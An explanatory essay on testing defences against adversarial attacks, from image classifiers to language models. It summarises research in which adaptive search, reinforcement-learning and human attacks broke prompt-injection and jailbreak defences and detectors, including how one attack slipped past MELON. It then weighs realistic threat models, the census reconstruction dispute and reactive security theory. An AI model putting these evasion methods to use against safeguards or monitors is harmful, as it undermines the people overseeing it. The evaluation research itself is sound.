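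Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack has failed because of an obstructed gradient:

- a single large step works better than many small ones;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack;
- the attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

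A properly working attack shouldn't produce any of these results. A white-box attacker, for example, can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if she does worse, something is wrong with her method. Other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the list doesn't cover every case.

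Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published detailed advice on testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen defences they tested from leading conferences, even though almost all had been through an adaptive test. Most were no more accurate under attack than an undefended model.

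Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss function that measured success poorly, so even a perfect search would have ended at an image that didn't fool the model. In most of these cases, as in 2018, the defence had hindered the test attack without removing the underlying weakness.

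*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) tried to automate part of the work. It offered better testing, but no guarantee of robustness.

### Twelve language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Many tested new defences on old lists of jailbreaks or ran a generic attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

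They assume the attacker has plenty of computing power at all three levels of access, from white-box access to seeing only the finished text. They accept a defence that relies on the attacker lacking computing power only if breaking it is beyond current technology, as with a good cipher. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how well each one works, selects the most promising and updates the method for the next round. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of it:

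- Gradient attacks calculate which changes to the text are likely to help. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for high scores. For each defence, this model received the methodology section of the paper that proposed it.
- Search attacks ask a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far, with feedback from the target system and a score from another model. Each search could make up to 800 queries.
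- Human attackers revise their attempts by hand.

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for an AI agent and adapted them after seeing what the agent did. But they weren't told whether a defence was in place, so they knew much less than the reinforcement-learning attacker.

The table shows the results of the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's test procedure, so they warn that the figures are not comparable across defences.

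| Type of defence | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% success |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more |
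| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The static attacks that came with the benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues compare such training with early adversarial training for images, which also used a fixed set of attacks and failed against new ones.

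The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest evidence against static tests. With no added defence, the static attack never succeeded against it, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who relied on the static test would have seen a perfect score and no reason to add a defence. GPT-5 Mini was also the main exception to the general failure of the defences. With Spotlighting, for example, the search attack succeeded 47% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise this rate, but they didn't test it.

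PIGuard scored better, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that detectors like this would resist attacks as well if developers tuned them to raise fewer false alarms. They still think detectors are worth having to stop unsophisticated attacks.

### How much did knowledge matter?

Tests of the MELON defence allow a rough comparison of how much attackers gain from adapting and from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from instructions hidden in the material it read. On Llama 3.3 70B, a static attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search that didn't know about MELON reached 76%, and one that knew how it worked reached 95% by finding injections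 that took effect only in the first run. Most of the increase came from adapting to feedback, at least on this model, though knowing the design removed most of the remaining protection.

The contest supports this. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of participants may have tried each scenario, while the search had only one run at it. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

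How effective MELON appears also depends on the measure. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of participants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Nasr and colleagues count the defence as broken because some attacks got through, but the drop might matter considerably to an attacker who had to pay for each attempt or risked a ban. The rates are only a rough guide, since the contest gave more points for shorter attacks and participants kept submitting shorter versions to see if they still worked.

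Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. In these designs, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material can't add a new action. This protection would hold even if the attacker knew the design. But many tasks can't be planned in advance because the actions they require depend on what the agent reads.

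### Jailbreak detectors in 2026

Researchers have since run full-knowledge tests on detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against an attacker with full access to both the model and the detector. The attacker used GCG, the automated method that searches for a short string of text, and added a term to the loss function that rewarded evading the detector. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

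An attack counted as successful only if it got the model to comply and escaped detection. On average, attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna, two fairly old open models. One detector, HiddenDetect, compares the model's internal state with the state typical of a refusal. On Llama 2, it caught 4% of the attacks tailored to it. In a separate test, it caught 83% of GCG prompts, which apparently weren't tailored to it.

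Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, did much better. Attacks on it succeeded 17% of the time on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. At every layer of the model, MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmless and harmful prompts, and records how highly the harmless ones rank among the prompt's nearest neighbours. The researchers tried several attacks on MTK and reported results for the most damaging one.

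The earlier history is a reason for caution about this result. A rank changes in jumps, like a rounded pixel, so the attacker couldn't follow its gradient and had to work on the underlying distances. It's unclear whether MTK is hard to fool or only hard to attack with gradients. Search or reinforcement-learning attacks like those Nasr and colleagues used would help to tell which, as would a test by someone other than MTK's designers.

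*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) attacks an existing defence and proposes a new one. JBShield is a detector that looks inside the model for two concepts, toxic content and jailbreaking. The researchers gave all its settings and thresholds to an attacker, who defeated it by suppressing only the signal for toxic content. They then designed a replacement called RTV and tested it against an attacker with equally complete knowledge of RTV, so the new defence didn't get an easier test than JBShield.

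### How an adaptive test goes wrong

A sound test begins with a stated threat model and an attack designed for the defence being tested. The tester should attack the whole system, including any preprocessing of the input, and try more than one method. She also has to check that the attack has stopped improving and that the score measures what a real attacker would want. *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds that researchers who test a detector should report how often the attack succeeds, so that a weak attack isn't mistaken for a good detector. Carlini and Wagner had already asked researchers to report false alarm rates, since a detector can catch every attack by flagging everything.

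A weak defence can look strong if the attack used to test it is allowed too few steps or too little change. In one test, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) ran a gradient attack on a detector for 100 steps on 20 prompts. The average detector score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt got below zero, the level needed to escape detection. Because the attack was restricted to small changes and hardly moved the score, the result gives little idea of what a less restricted attack would do. Even with a good attack, 20 failures out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The paper also reports attacks that changed the text itself, with and without gradients, and these are closer to what a real attacker would do.

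A generic attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence's strength. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers, addresses some common mistakes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its variety of attacks and its automatic checks that each attack has converged. These features make results easier to compare, but a fixed set of attacks can't be tailored to a new defence's design.

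Some researchers deliberately choose a weaker test. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors only against published jailbreaks and explicitly excludes adaptive attackers. This is a reasonable way to find failures, because an informed attacker can also use the published attacks that a detector misses, but it can't establish that a detector is robust.

The scorer can also be wrong. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, they tried to make the model print a certain phrase, and scored each attack by how likely the model was to print it. In one version, the attacking model could choose the phrase, and it learnt to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to continue it. This earned high scores but revealed nothing about StruQ. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none of them exploited the scorer. In the contest, software decided whether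 an attack had worked, but it was sometimes wrong and human judges had to settle appeals.

### Why language models make testing harder

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, to search for and to measure than attacks on image classifiers. In image research, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, and it succeeds if the model's answer is "harmful", a term with no formal definition. People without the relevant expertise often can't tell whether instructions for making a bomb would work.

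The search is harder for language models because text doesn't change smoothly. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different, so gradients are a poor guide. Rando and colleagues note that people still find better jailbreaks than algorithms do. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier, where testers had a search method that usually worked. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks later succeeded often enough to suggest that the gap between algorithms and people has narrowed, though their search still failed in nearly a third of the scenarios that people solved.

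Testers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. The judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one. An attack may also fool both the defence and the judge, so that testers record a success as a failure. In the extreme case, a developer could build the judge into the defence and block everything it flags as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed some harmful answers.

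Companies also update their models without announcing it, often to block newly reported attacks. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users. But if an attack works in March and fails in May, outside researchers can't tell whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that one attack, and they can no longer test the March version.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Another objection is that several layers of defence, with some details kept secret, may make failures rare enough. They accept that this approach has helped users but worry that it keeps researchers from finding serious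 flaws. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack but see much less progress against the strongest attacks.

They recommend that researchers say whether a paper is about a real vulnerability or about understanding attacks in general. They think an attack is worth demonstrating if the possible harm is clear and immediate, even when nobody can measure it precisely. For understanding attacks in general, they prefer narrow, precisely defined problems, like the pixel limits in the image research. Even that problem remains unsolved after a decade of work, and they argue that researchers who can't make progress on such well-defined problems have little hope of securing language models in general.

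## The case for testing against attackers as they are

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) takes a less favourable view of the research on tiny pixel changes than Rando and colleagues do. Gilmer and his colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. They concluded that most papers on defending against such changes had studied a toy problem and presented it as a security problem.

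Researchers who want tests to model real attackers make four arguments. First, attackers take the easiest route, which often isn't an attack on the model. Second, a worst-case standard rejects defences that would make attacks harder. Third, protecting against imaginary attackers reduces accuracy, increases refusals or adds noise. Fourth, nobody can refute a claim that some attacker might succeed.

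### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on adversarial examples often warn that someone could subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can cover the number plate with fake mud. Real attackers don't care about subtlety. People who illegally stream a boxing match may crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.

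Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found no incident in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, list the tricks as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

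*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, still says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a detector. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The phishing data have an important gap because they cover only pages about which the detector was unsure. The detector would have confidently labelled a page that fooled it completely as harmless, so the analysts might never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

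An attacker may also find the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows the same steps as GCG but tries random changes and keeps the best. Gradients make the search more efficient, but a test that uses them can still reveal a weakness that an attacker without them could find by trial and error.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how easily an attacker can succeed by trial and error. They took the best defence then available against small pixel changes on handwritten digits, and drew a line across each image at a random angle. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, and no knowledge of the model. A second attack, which altered only the background pixels, reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The usual test was too generous in giving the attacker complete knowledge of the model, but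 too strict in not letting her draw a line on the image.

Whether an attacker has an easier route than attacking the model also depends on the system around it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) points out that someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis would find it easier to edit the medical record than to alter the scan undetected. A public chatbot is different, because the model is the part that strangers can reach, and attempting a jailbreak takes only the time to write a message.

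### Defences that raise the attacker's costs

Athalye and colleagues wrote that limiting an attacker to a few thousand steps was not meaningful. Eykholt and colleagues think that testing without such limits has held back useful defences, because a defence must then be almost perfect and work without help from the rest of the system. A bank locks an account after a few wrong guesses, so the password doesn't have to withstand unlimited ones.

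They tried the same idea on an image classifier. They added a detector called Blacklight, which raises an alarm if a new image closely resembles one of the last 50, because most attacks send the model a series of nearly identical images. Without the detector, every attack in 100 trials eventually succeeded, even though the classifier had been through adversarial training. With it, a gradient attack succeeded 7 times out of 100, and a black-box method called Square Attack succeeded 13 times.

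They then let the attacker adapt by sending harmless images between the steps of the attack. With 35 harmless images after each step, the gradient attack succeeded 25 times and Square Attack 23 times. They report that the success rate was close to 100% with more than 35.

The gradient attack took about seven steps on average without the detector, so this disguise would add only a few hundred harmless queries, which matters little if the attacker can easily send that many. The disguise is riskier if she doesn't know how many images the detector stores, because guessing too low gets her caught. She could also divide the attack among several accounts, and the detector would then have to compare all users with one another. Someone who has the model's parameters can run a gradient attack on her own computer, where Blacklight can't detect it, so the detector is useful mainly against people who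 have to query the real system.

Even a modest rise in cost can make a crime unprofitable. Florêncio and Herley argued this about ordinary internet crime in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They asked why most people come to no harm online when so many have weak security. Their answer was that a criminal who attacks millions of people needs to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs more than the criminal would get from the accounts they open.

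The same calculation shows what MELON might be worth. At the contest's success rates of 11.1% without it and 0.4% with it, a criminal would need about 250 attempts per success instead of nine. If each attempt cost him $1 in labour and banned accounts, and a success was worth $50, his profit of about $41 per success would become a loss of about $200. If a success was worth $1,000, he would carry on because he would still make about $750.

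Researchers rarely do this arithmetic. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Yet effort can matter more than the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first.

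### Knowledge, money and motive

An attacker can be unrealistic because she knows too much, has too many resources, or would gain nothing from the attack. Each problem requires a different correction to the test.

Eykholt and colleagues give an example of an attack that assumes too much knowledge. The published attack showed how a nurse or doctor could look at a patient's records without alerting the software that monitors access. The attacker needed the details of that software and, even in the version with partial knowledge, 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 entries from that week. A technician might have the whole log, but could probably bypass the software altogether.

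Real attackers would have little motive to carry out some attacks that copy a model by querying it. For example, researchers have copied a translation model for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues calculate that a thief would have to repeat this more than 5,000 times to rival a service with over 100 languages, and might as well build the system from scratch.

Practitioners' reports support part of this criticism. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that researchers often assume attackers have information that they would seldom have in practice, but that each threat model in the survey applied to some real systems.

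An attacker has to pay for every attempt, but one person who discovers how a filter works can tell everyone else. A tester could therefore assume that the attacker knows the design, as Kerckhoffs advised, but still limit the attacker to a realistic budget and number of accounts. This would credit defences like MELON for making attacks more expensive without relying on the attacker's ignorance, which may not last.

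### What robustness costs

Even a defence that works may do more harm than the attacks it stops. PIGuard, for example, nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed. Raff and colleagues worked out when such a loss is worthwhile. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs.

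If every error is equally harmful, the better model is the one with the lower error rate. The ordinary model's error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p and the robust model's is 1 − A + z, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy on clean inputs, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. These rates are equal when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is better only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

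The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is often much larger. In the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 93.1% to 82.6% and raised accuracy under a gradient attack from 2.3% to 51.6%. At these rates, the adversarially trained model makes fewer errors overall than the original only if more than about 17.5% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another robust model, with a threshold of 7.1%.

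The conclusion can reverse if attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. Suppose an ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Solving the same break-even condition for z gives

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

If an attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, and 1% of inputs are attacks, a developer could give up as much as 48 points of accuracy for robustness. Raff and colleagues accept that an attack can do that much more damage, for instance if a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return the money. They recommend robust models in a few situations, such as antivirus software that users can take apart at home, or a company whose data has already been stolen. In both cases, the attacker really can have white-box access.

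The formula also treats p as fixed, but attackers will send more attacks if they find that attacks work. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which would let a company estimate p and notice if it rose.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how much the number of errors matters. They argued that a defence which makes more errors on ordinary images is less secure, because an attacker can try ordinary images until one fools it. Goodfellow replied that the number usually matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

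All these drawbacks come from deploying a defence. Testing one against an informed attacker doesn't make a model less accurate for anyone. A developer who learns from a test that a filter is weak can still decide that a stronger one would block too many harmless requests.

### Training on attacks that couldn't happen

Developers might accept the drawbacks of defending against imaginary attackers if this also stopped real ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training models on unrealistic attacks to harden them, then attacking them with realistic ones. Such training would be useful because realistic attacks are slow to generate. A realistic change to a malicious program took 45 seconds to generate, since the altered program still had to run, while an unrealistic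 change took 0.002 seconds.

For text, the unrealistic attack changed letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one, TextFooler, swapped in synonyms. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), both attacks altered measurements of network traffic, but only the realistic one, FENCE, kept them consistent with one another. For example, total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The table shows how often each model was right under the realistic attack.

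| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |

Unrealistic training helped a little with text and fully protected the botnet detectors, at least against this attack. It also reduced the botnet detectors' ordinary performance less than realistic training did. For malware, it failed entirely, according to *From Testing to Defenses*, a later summary of the work. Generating more unrealistic examples didn't close the gap for text or malware.

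Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the changes each attack made. In the botnet data, both attacks pushed the measurements in nearly the same direction. In the malware data, they pushed in different directions, and the realistic attack made much larger changes. In text, the directions were similar, but the misspelt sentences were clustered more tightly in the model's internal representation than the sentences with synonyms.

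This weakens the idea that preparing for a stronger attacker automatically protects against a weaker one. A proof that no change of a certain size can fool a model would cover every realistic change of that size, but training on a sample of unrealistic changes does not give that guarantee.

But the experiment provides little evidence about informed attackers, because FENCE also uses gradients. FENCE changes the traffic in realistic ways, but few criminals would know enough about the detector to run it. The results may also not hold for other models, since the researchers used one type of model and one hardening method for each task.

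### Noise in the 2020 census

The largest real-world dispute over the drawbacks of protection concerns the US census. By law, the Census Bureau may not publish anything that identifies a respondent. In 2010, it protected people mainly by swapping some households between areas and publishing only totals, many of them for single blocks. It later attacked those tables itself, using the totals to reconstruct a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 309 million residents. It then matched these records with commercial lists of names and addresses. It reported that 46% of the reconstructed records agreed exactly with the confidential ones, and that it had correctly identified 17% of the population.

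The attacker in this test was fairly realistic, an outsider with public tables, purchased data and a lot of computing power. The Bureau's remedy for 2020 was differential privacy, whose guarantee also covers an attacker who knows every census return but one.

Ruggles and colleagues objected in *Differential Privacy and Census Data* (2019) that the law did not require such strict protection and that the noise would damage research. Kenny and colleagues found in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021) that a trial version systematically undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts. They warned that this could make it impossible to draw electoral districts with equal populations under the usual legal standard.

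In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Ruggles and Van Riper then questioned the evidence of a threat. They pointed out that the Bureau hadn't checked how many matches would occur by chance. Suppose there are 80 possible ages and two sexes, all 160 combinations are equally common, and a block has 100 residents. A made-up person then has about a 47% chance of matching the age and sex of someone on the block. Ruggles and Van Riper concluded from their own simulation that chance would produce most of the Bureau's matches.

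In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), Abowd and colleagues replied for the Bureau that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct. Within such blocks, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. Guessing the most common answer on the block would be wrong for all of them, so this result is much harder to attribute to luck. *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) used a different method and also found that reconstructions from census tables clearly beat guesses based on the general population.

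These replies show that an outsider could learn something from the tables, but not that anyone would try, because the evidence comes from researchers' attacks. The Bureau also compromised on the final settings. After complaints about accuracy, it raised ε for the records of individuals in the redistricting data to 17.14. This allows a factor of about 28 million, so the inequality alone hardly restrains an informed adversary. The noise may still stop the reconstruction that the Bureau had demonstrated, and Abowd and colleagues present evidence that it does. But their evidence concerns a particular attack, and is the kind that critics of worst-case testing had asked for.

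### Claims that no evidence can refute

A successful attack may come tomorrow however long a system has gone without one, so nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that this makes it impossible to refute the claim that a security measure is necessary, since doing so would require finding a system that is secure without it. New evidence can therefore add measures to the list of those considered necessary, but it can never remove one.

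For example, experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each would have to remember 4,525 bits (including which password goes with which account), which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of π. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the advice, because a thief might guess the password next week.

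Mathematical proofs have the same problem, because they start from assumptions about attackers. If those assumptions understate what attackers can do, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake, but no attack will show that they overstate it. The informed adversary is one such assumption, so a developer who overestimates attackers by relying on it may go on accepting the drawbacks of unnecessary protection indefinitely.

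Herley's argument doesn't apply to every use of a strong test. He accepts that claims that a defence is sufficient are testable, since one successful attack refutes them. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should improve through such counterexamples, as scientific theories do. But Herley's argument does undermine the inference from "an informed attacker broke this filter" to "nobody should deploy a chatbot without a better one".

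He suggests making such a recommendation testable by stating the conditions under which the measure should visibly improve outcomes. For example, a developer might predict that, among companies whose AI assistants read outside email, those with a new filter will lose fewer files over the next year than those without it.

This is often difficult. A backup defence makes no difference until the main one fails. If an attack harms one user in a million each year, a company might have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a measure helps. Herley also assumes that people recognise harm when it occurs. If someone uses a model to infer a patient's diagnosis and then refuses her a job without saying why, she and the hospital may never find out, and the comparison will show no difference between a model that leaks and one that doesn't.

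## The case for patching defences after attacks are observed

Testers who model real attackers have to predict what those attackers want and what resources they will commit, and they may be wrong. Supporters of reactive defence prefer to deploy a system, see which attacks people make, and strengthen it against those. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) gave a mathematical justification for this approach, which security experts often dismiss as chasing the latest bug. They proved that a defender who follows a sensible rule for responding to past attacks does almost as well, in the long run, as one who studied the whole system beforehand and chose the best fixed defence.

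### Bricks in a hallway

Barth and colleagues represent a system as an attack graph, a set of states joined by arrows called edges. In a company's data centre, the states might be control of the public web server and control of the customer database. An edge leads from the server to the database if someone who controls the server can use it to attack the database. An attack is a path along these edges from a starting point, and the attacker collects a reward at each state on the path, such as the card numbers in the database.

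The defender has a fixed budget B to divide among the edges, for example by assigning staff to them. Spending on an edge makes it more expensive to use but never closes it. Barth and colleagues compare this to building a brick wall across a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. The width stands for the edge's attack surface, w. If the defender spends d(e) on each edge e, an attack along the path a costs the attacker

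$$\text{cost}(a,d)=\sum_{e\in a}\frac{d(e)}{w(e)} .$$

The attacker's profit is the reward minus the cost of the attack. Barth and colleagues hope that attackers who earn too little will go elsewhere, as do Florêncio and Herley in their account of internet crime.

Barth and colleagues model defence as improving gradually, as a wall does with each added brick, although half a patch stops nobody in practice. They chose this model because they had in mind a security chief, who decides how many people work on each part of a system and sees many small patches add up.

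### Moving the budget towards attacked edges

The game runs for many rounds. In each round the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and picks a path, and the defender then finds out which edges the attacker used. The defender never learns the rewards and knows nothing about edges that nobody has attacked. At the start the defender knows nothing about any edge, so the first attack meets no resistance.

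Barth and colleagues' rule gives every attacked edge a weight and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. If all attack surfaces equal 1, and the defender has seen t attacks on n different edges, an edge that attackers have used k times gets the weight

$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{t+1}}\right)^{k}.$$

Suppose attackers have used one edge three times and another once. The number in brackets is about 1.53, so the weights are 3.56 and 1.53, and the edge attacked three times gets 70% of the budget. A defender who responded only to the latest attack would put the whole budget on the edge used last, and an attacker who saw this could use the other edge at no cost. The number in brackets shrinks as attacks accumulate, so each new attack on a known edge shifts less of the budget.

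### The cost of not knowing in advance

Barth and colleagues compared this defender with a proactive one, who knows the whole graph from the start but has to choose one division of the budget and keep it. Take any sequence of T attacks and any fixed division. Under the reactive rule, the attacker's average profit per round exceeds what the same attacks would have earned against the fixed division by at most

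$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\left(\ln|E|+\overline{w^{-1}}\right)}{T},$$

where |E| is the number of edges and the last term in brackets is the average of 1/w. Researchers in online learning call such a difference regret.

With 1,000 rounds, 100 edges and attack surfaces of 1, the two parts are 0.048B and 0.0056B. The attacker therefore gains at most about 5.4% of the budget per round from the defender's initial ignorance (budget and profit are in the same units). The limit would be 21% after only 100 rounds, and 7.8% with 10,000 edges and 1,000 rounds, so cutting the number of rounds tenfold raises it much more than increasing the number of edges a hundredfold.

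No reactive rule could do much better. Suppose a system has two edges and the attacker tosses a coin each round to choose between them. However the defender divides the budget, the attacker's average cost per round is half of it. But over 1,000 rounds, the edge chosen more often will come up about 513 times on average. A defender who knew in advance which edge that would be could put the whole budget there and raise the attacker's average cost per round by 1.3% of the budget. The formula's limit for this case is 2.0%.

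However, 5% of the budget may be a large share of what the attacker pays. If every attack uses the same edge, the best fixed defence costs her the whole of B each time, and the reactive defence costs her at least 94% of that. If she instead spreads her attacks evenly over 100 separate ways in, no fixed defence can cost her more than 1% of B on average. The formula allows a shortfall of up to 5.4% of B, so in this case it doesn't guarantee that she pays anything.

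Barth and colleagues also prove a result about the attacker's ratio of reward to cost, which they call the return on attack. For a system with 100 edges, only one of which leads in from outside, their formula requires about 1,560 rounds to guarantee that this return is at most double what it would be under the best fixed defence. If ten edges lead in from outside, it requires about 156,000. The rule may work sooner than the proof guarantees, but the theory gives most support to reacting when a system has few entrances or a long record of attacks. A public chatbot probably has many entrances and receives many attacks.

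### When reacting does better

The proactive defender in these theorems knows everything about the system, which few real defenders do. Suppose a company has 100 databases, each behind its own edge, and attackers want only one of them. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one can do little better than spend 1% of the budget on each. Reaching the target then costs the attacker a hundredth of what it would have if the defender had known which database to protect. A reactive defender sees which database the attackers go for and moves the budget there.

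A proactive defender can also misjudge the attackers' motives. Suppose there are two targets, worth 1 and 10, and a budget of 9. If attackers want the largest profit, the best defence is to spend all 9 on the richer target, which leaves a profit of 1 on either. But if they want the largest return for each unit of cost, that defence fails badly, because the poorer target costs nothing to attack. The reactive defender uses the same rule whichever goal the attackers have.

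Some attackers also overlook good opportunities. Barth and colleagues imagine a software company that finds five equally serious flaws in its product. A proactive company divides its effort equally among them, while a reactive one can concentrate on the flaw that attackers are using. Testers who model realistic attackers hope to save effort in the same way, but they have to predict which flaw attackers will use.

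### An informed attacker, and no catastrophes

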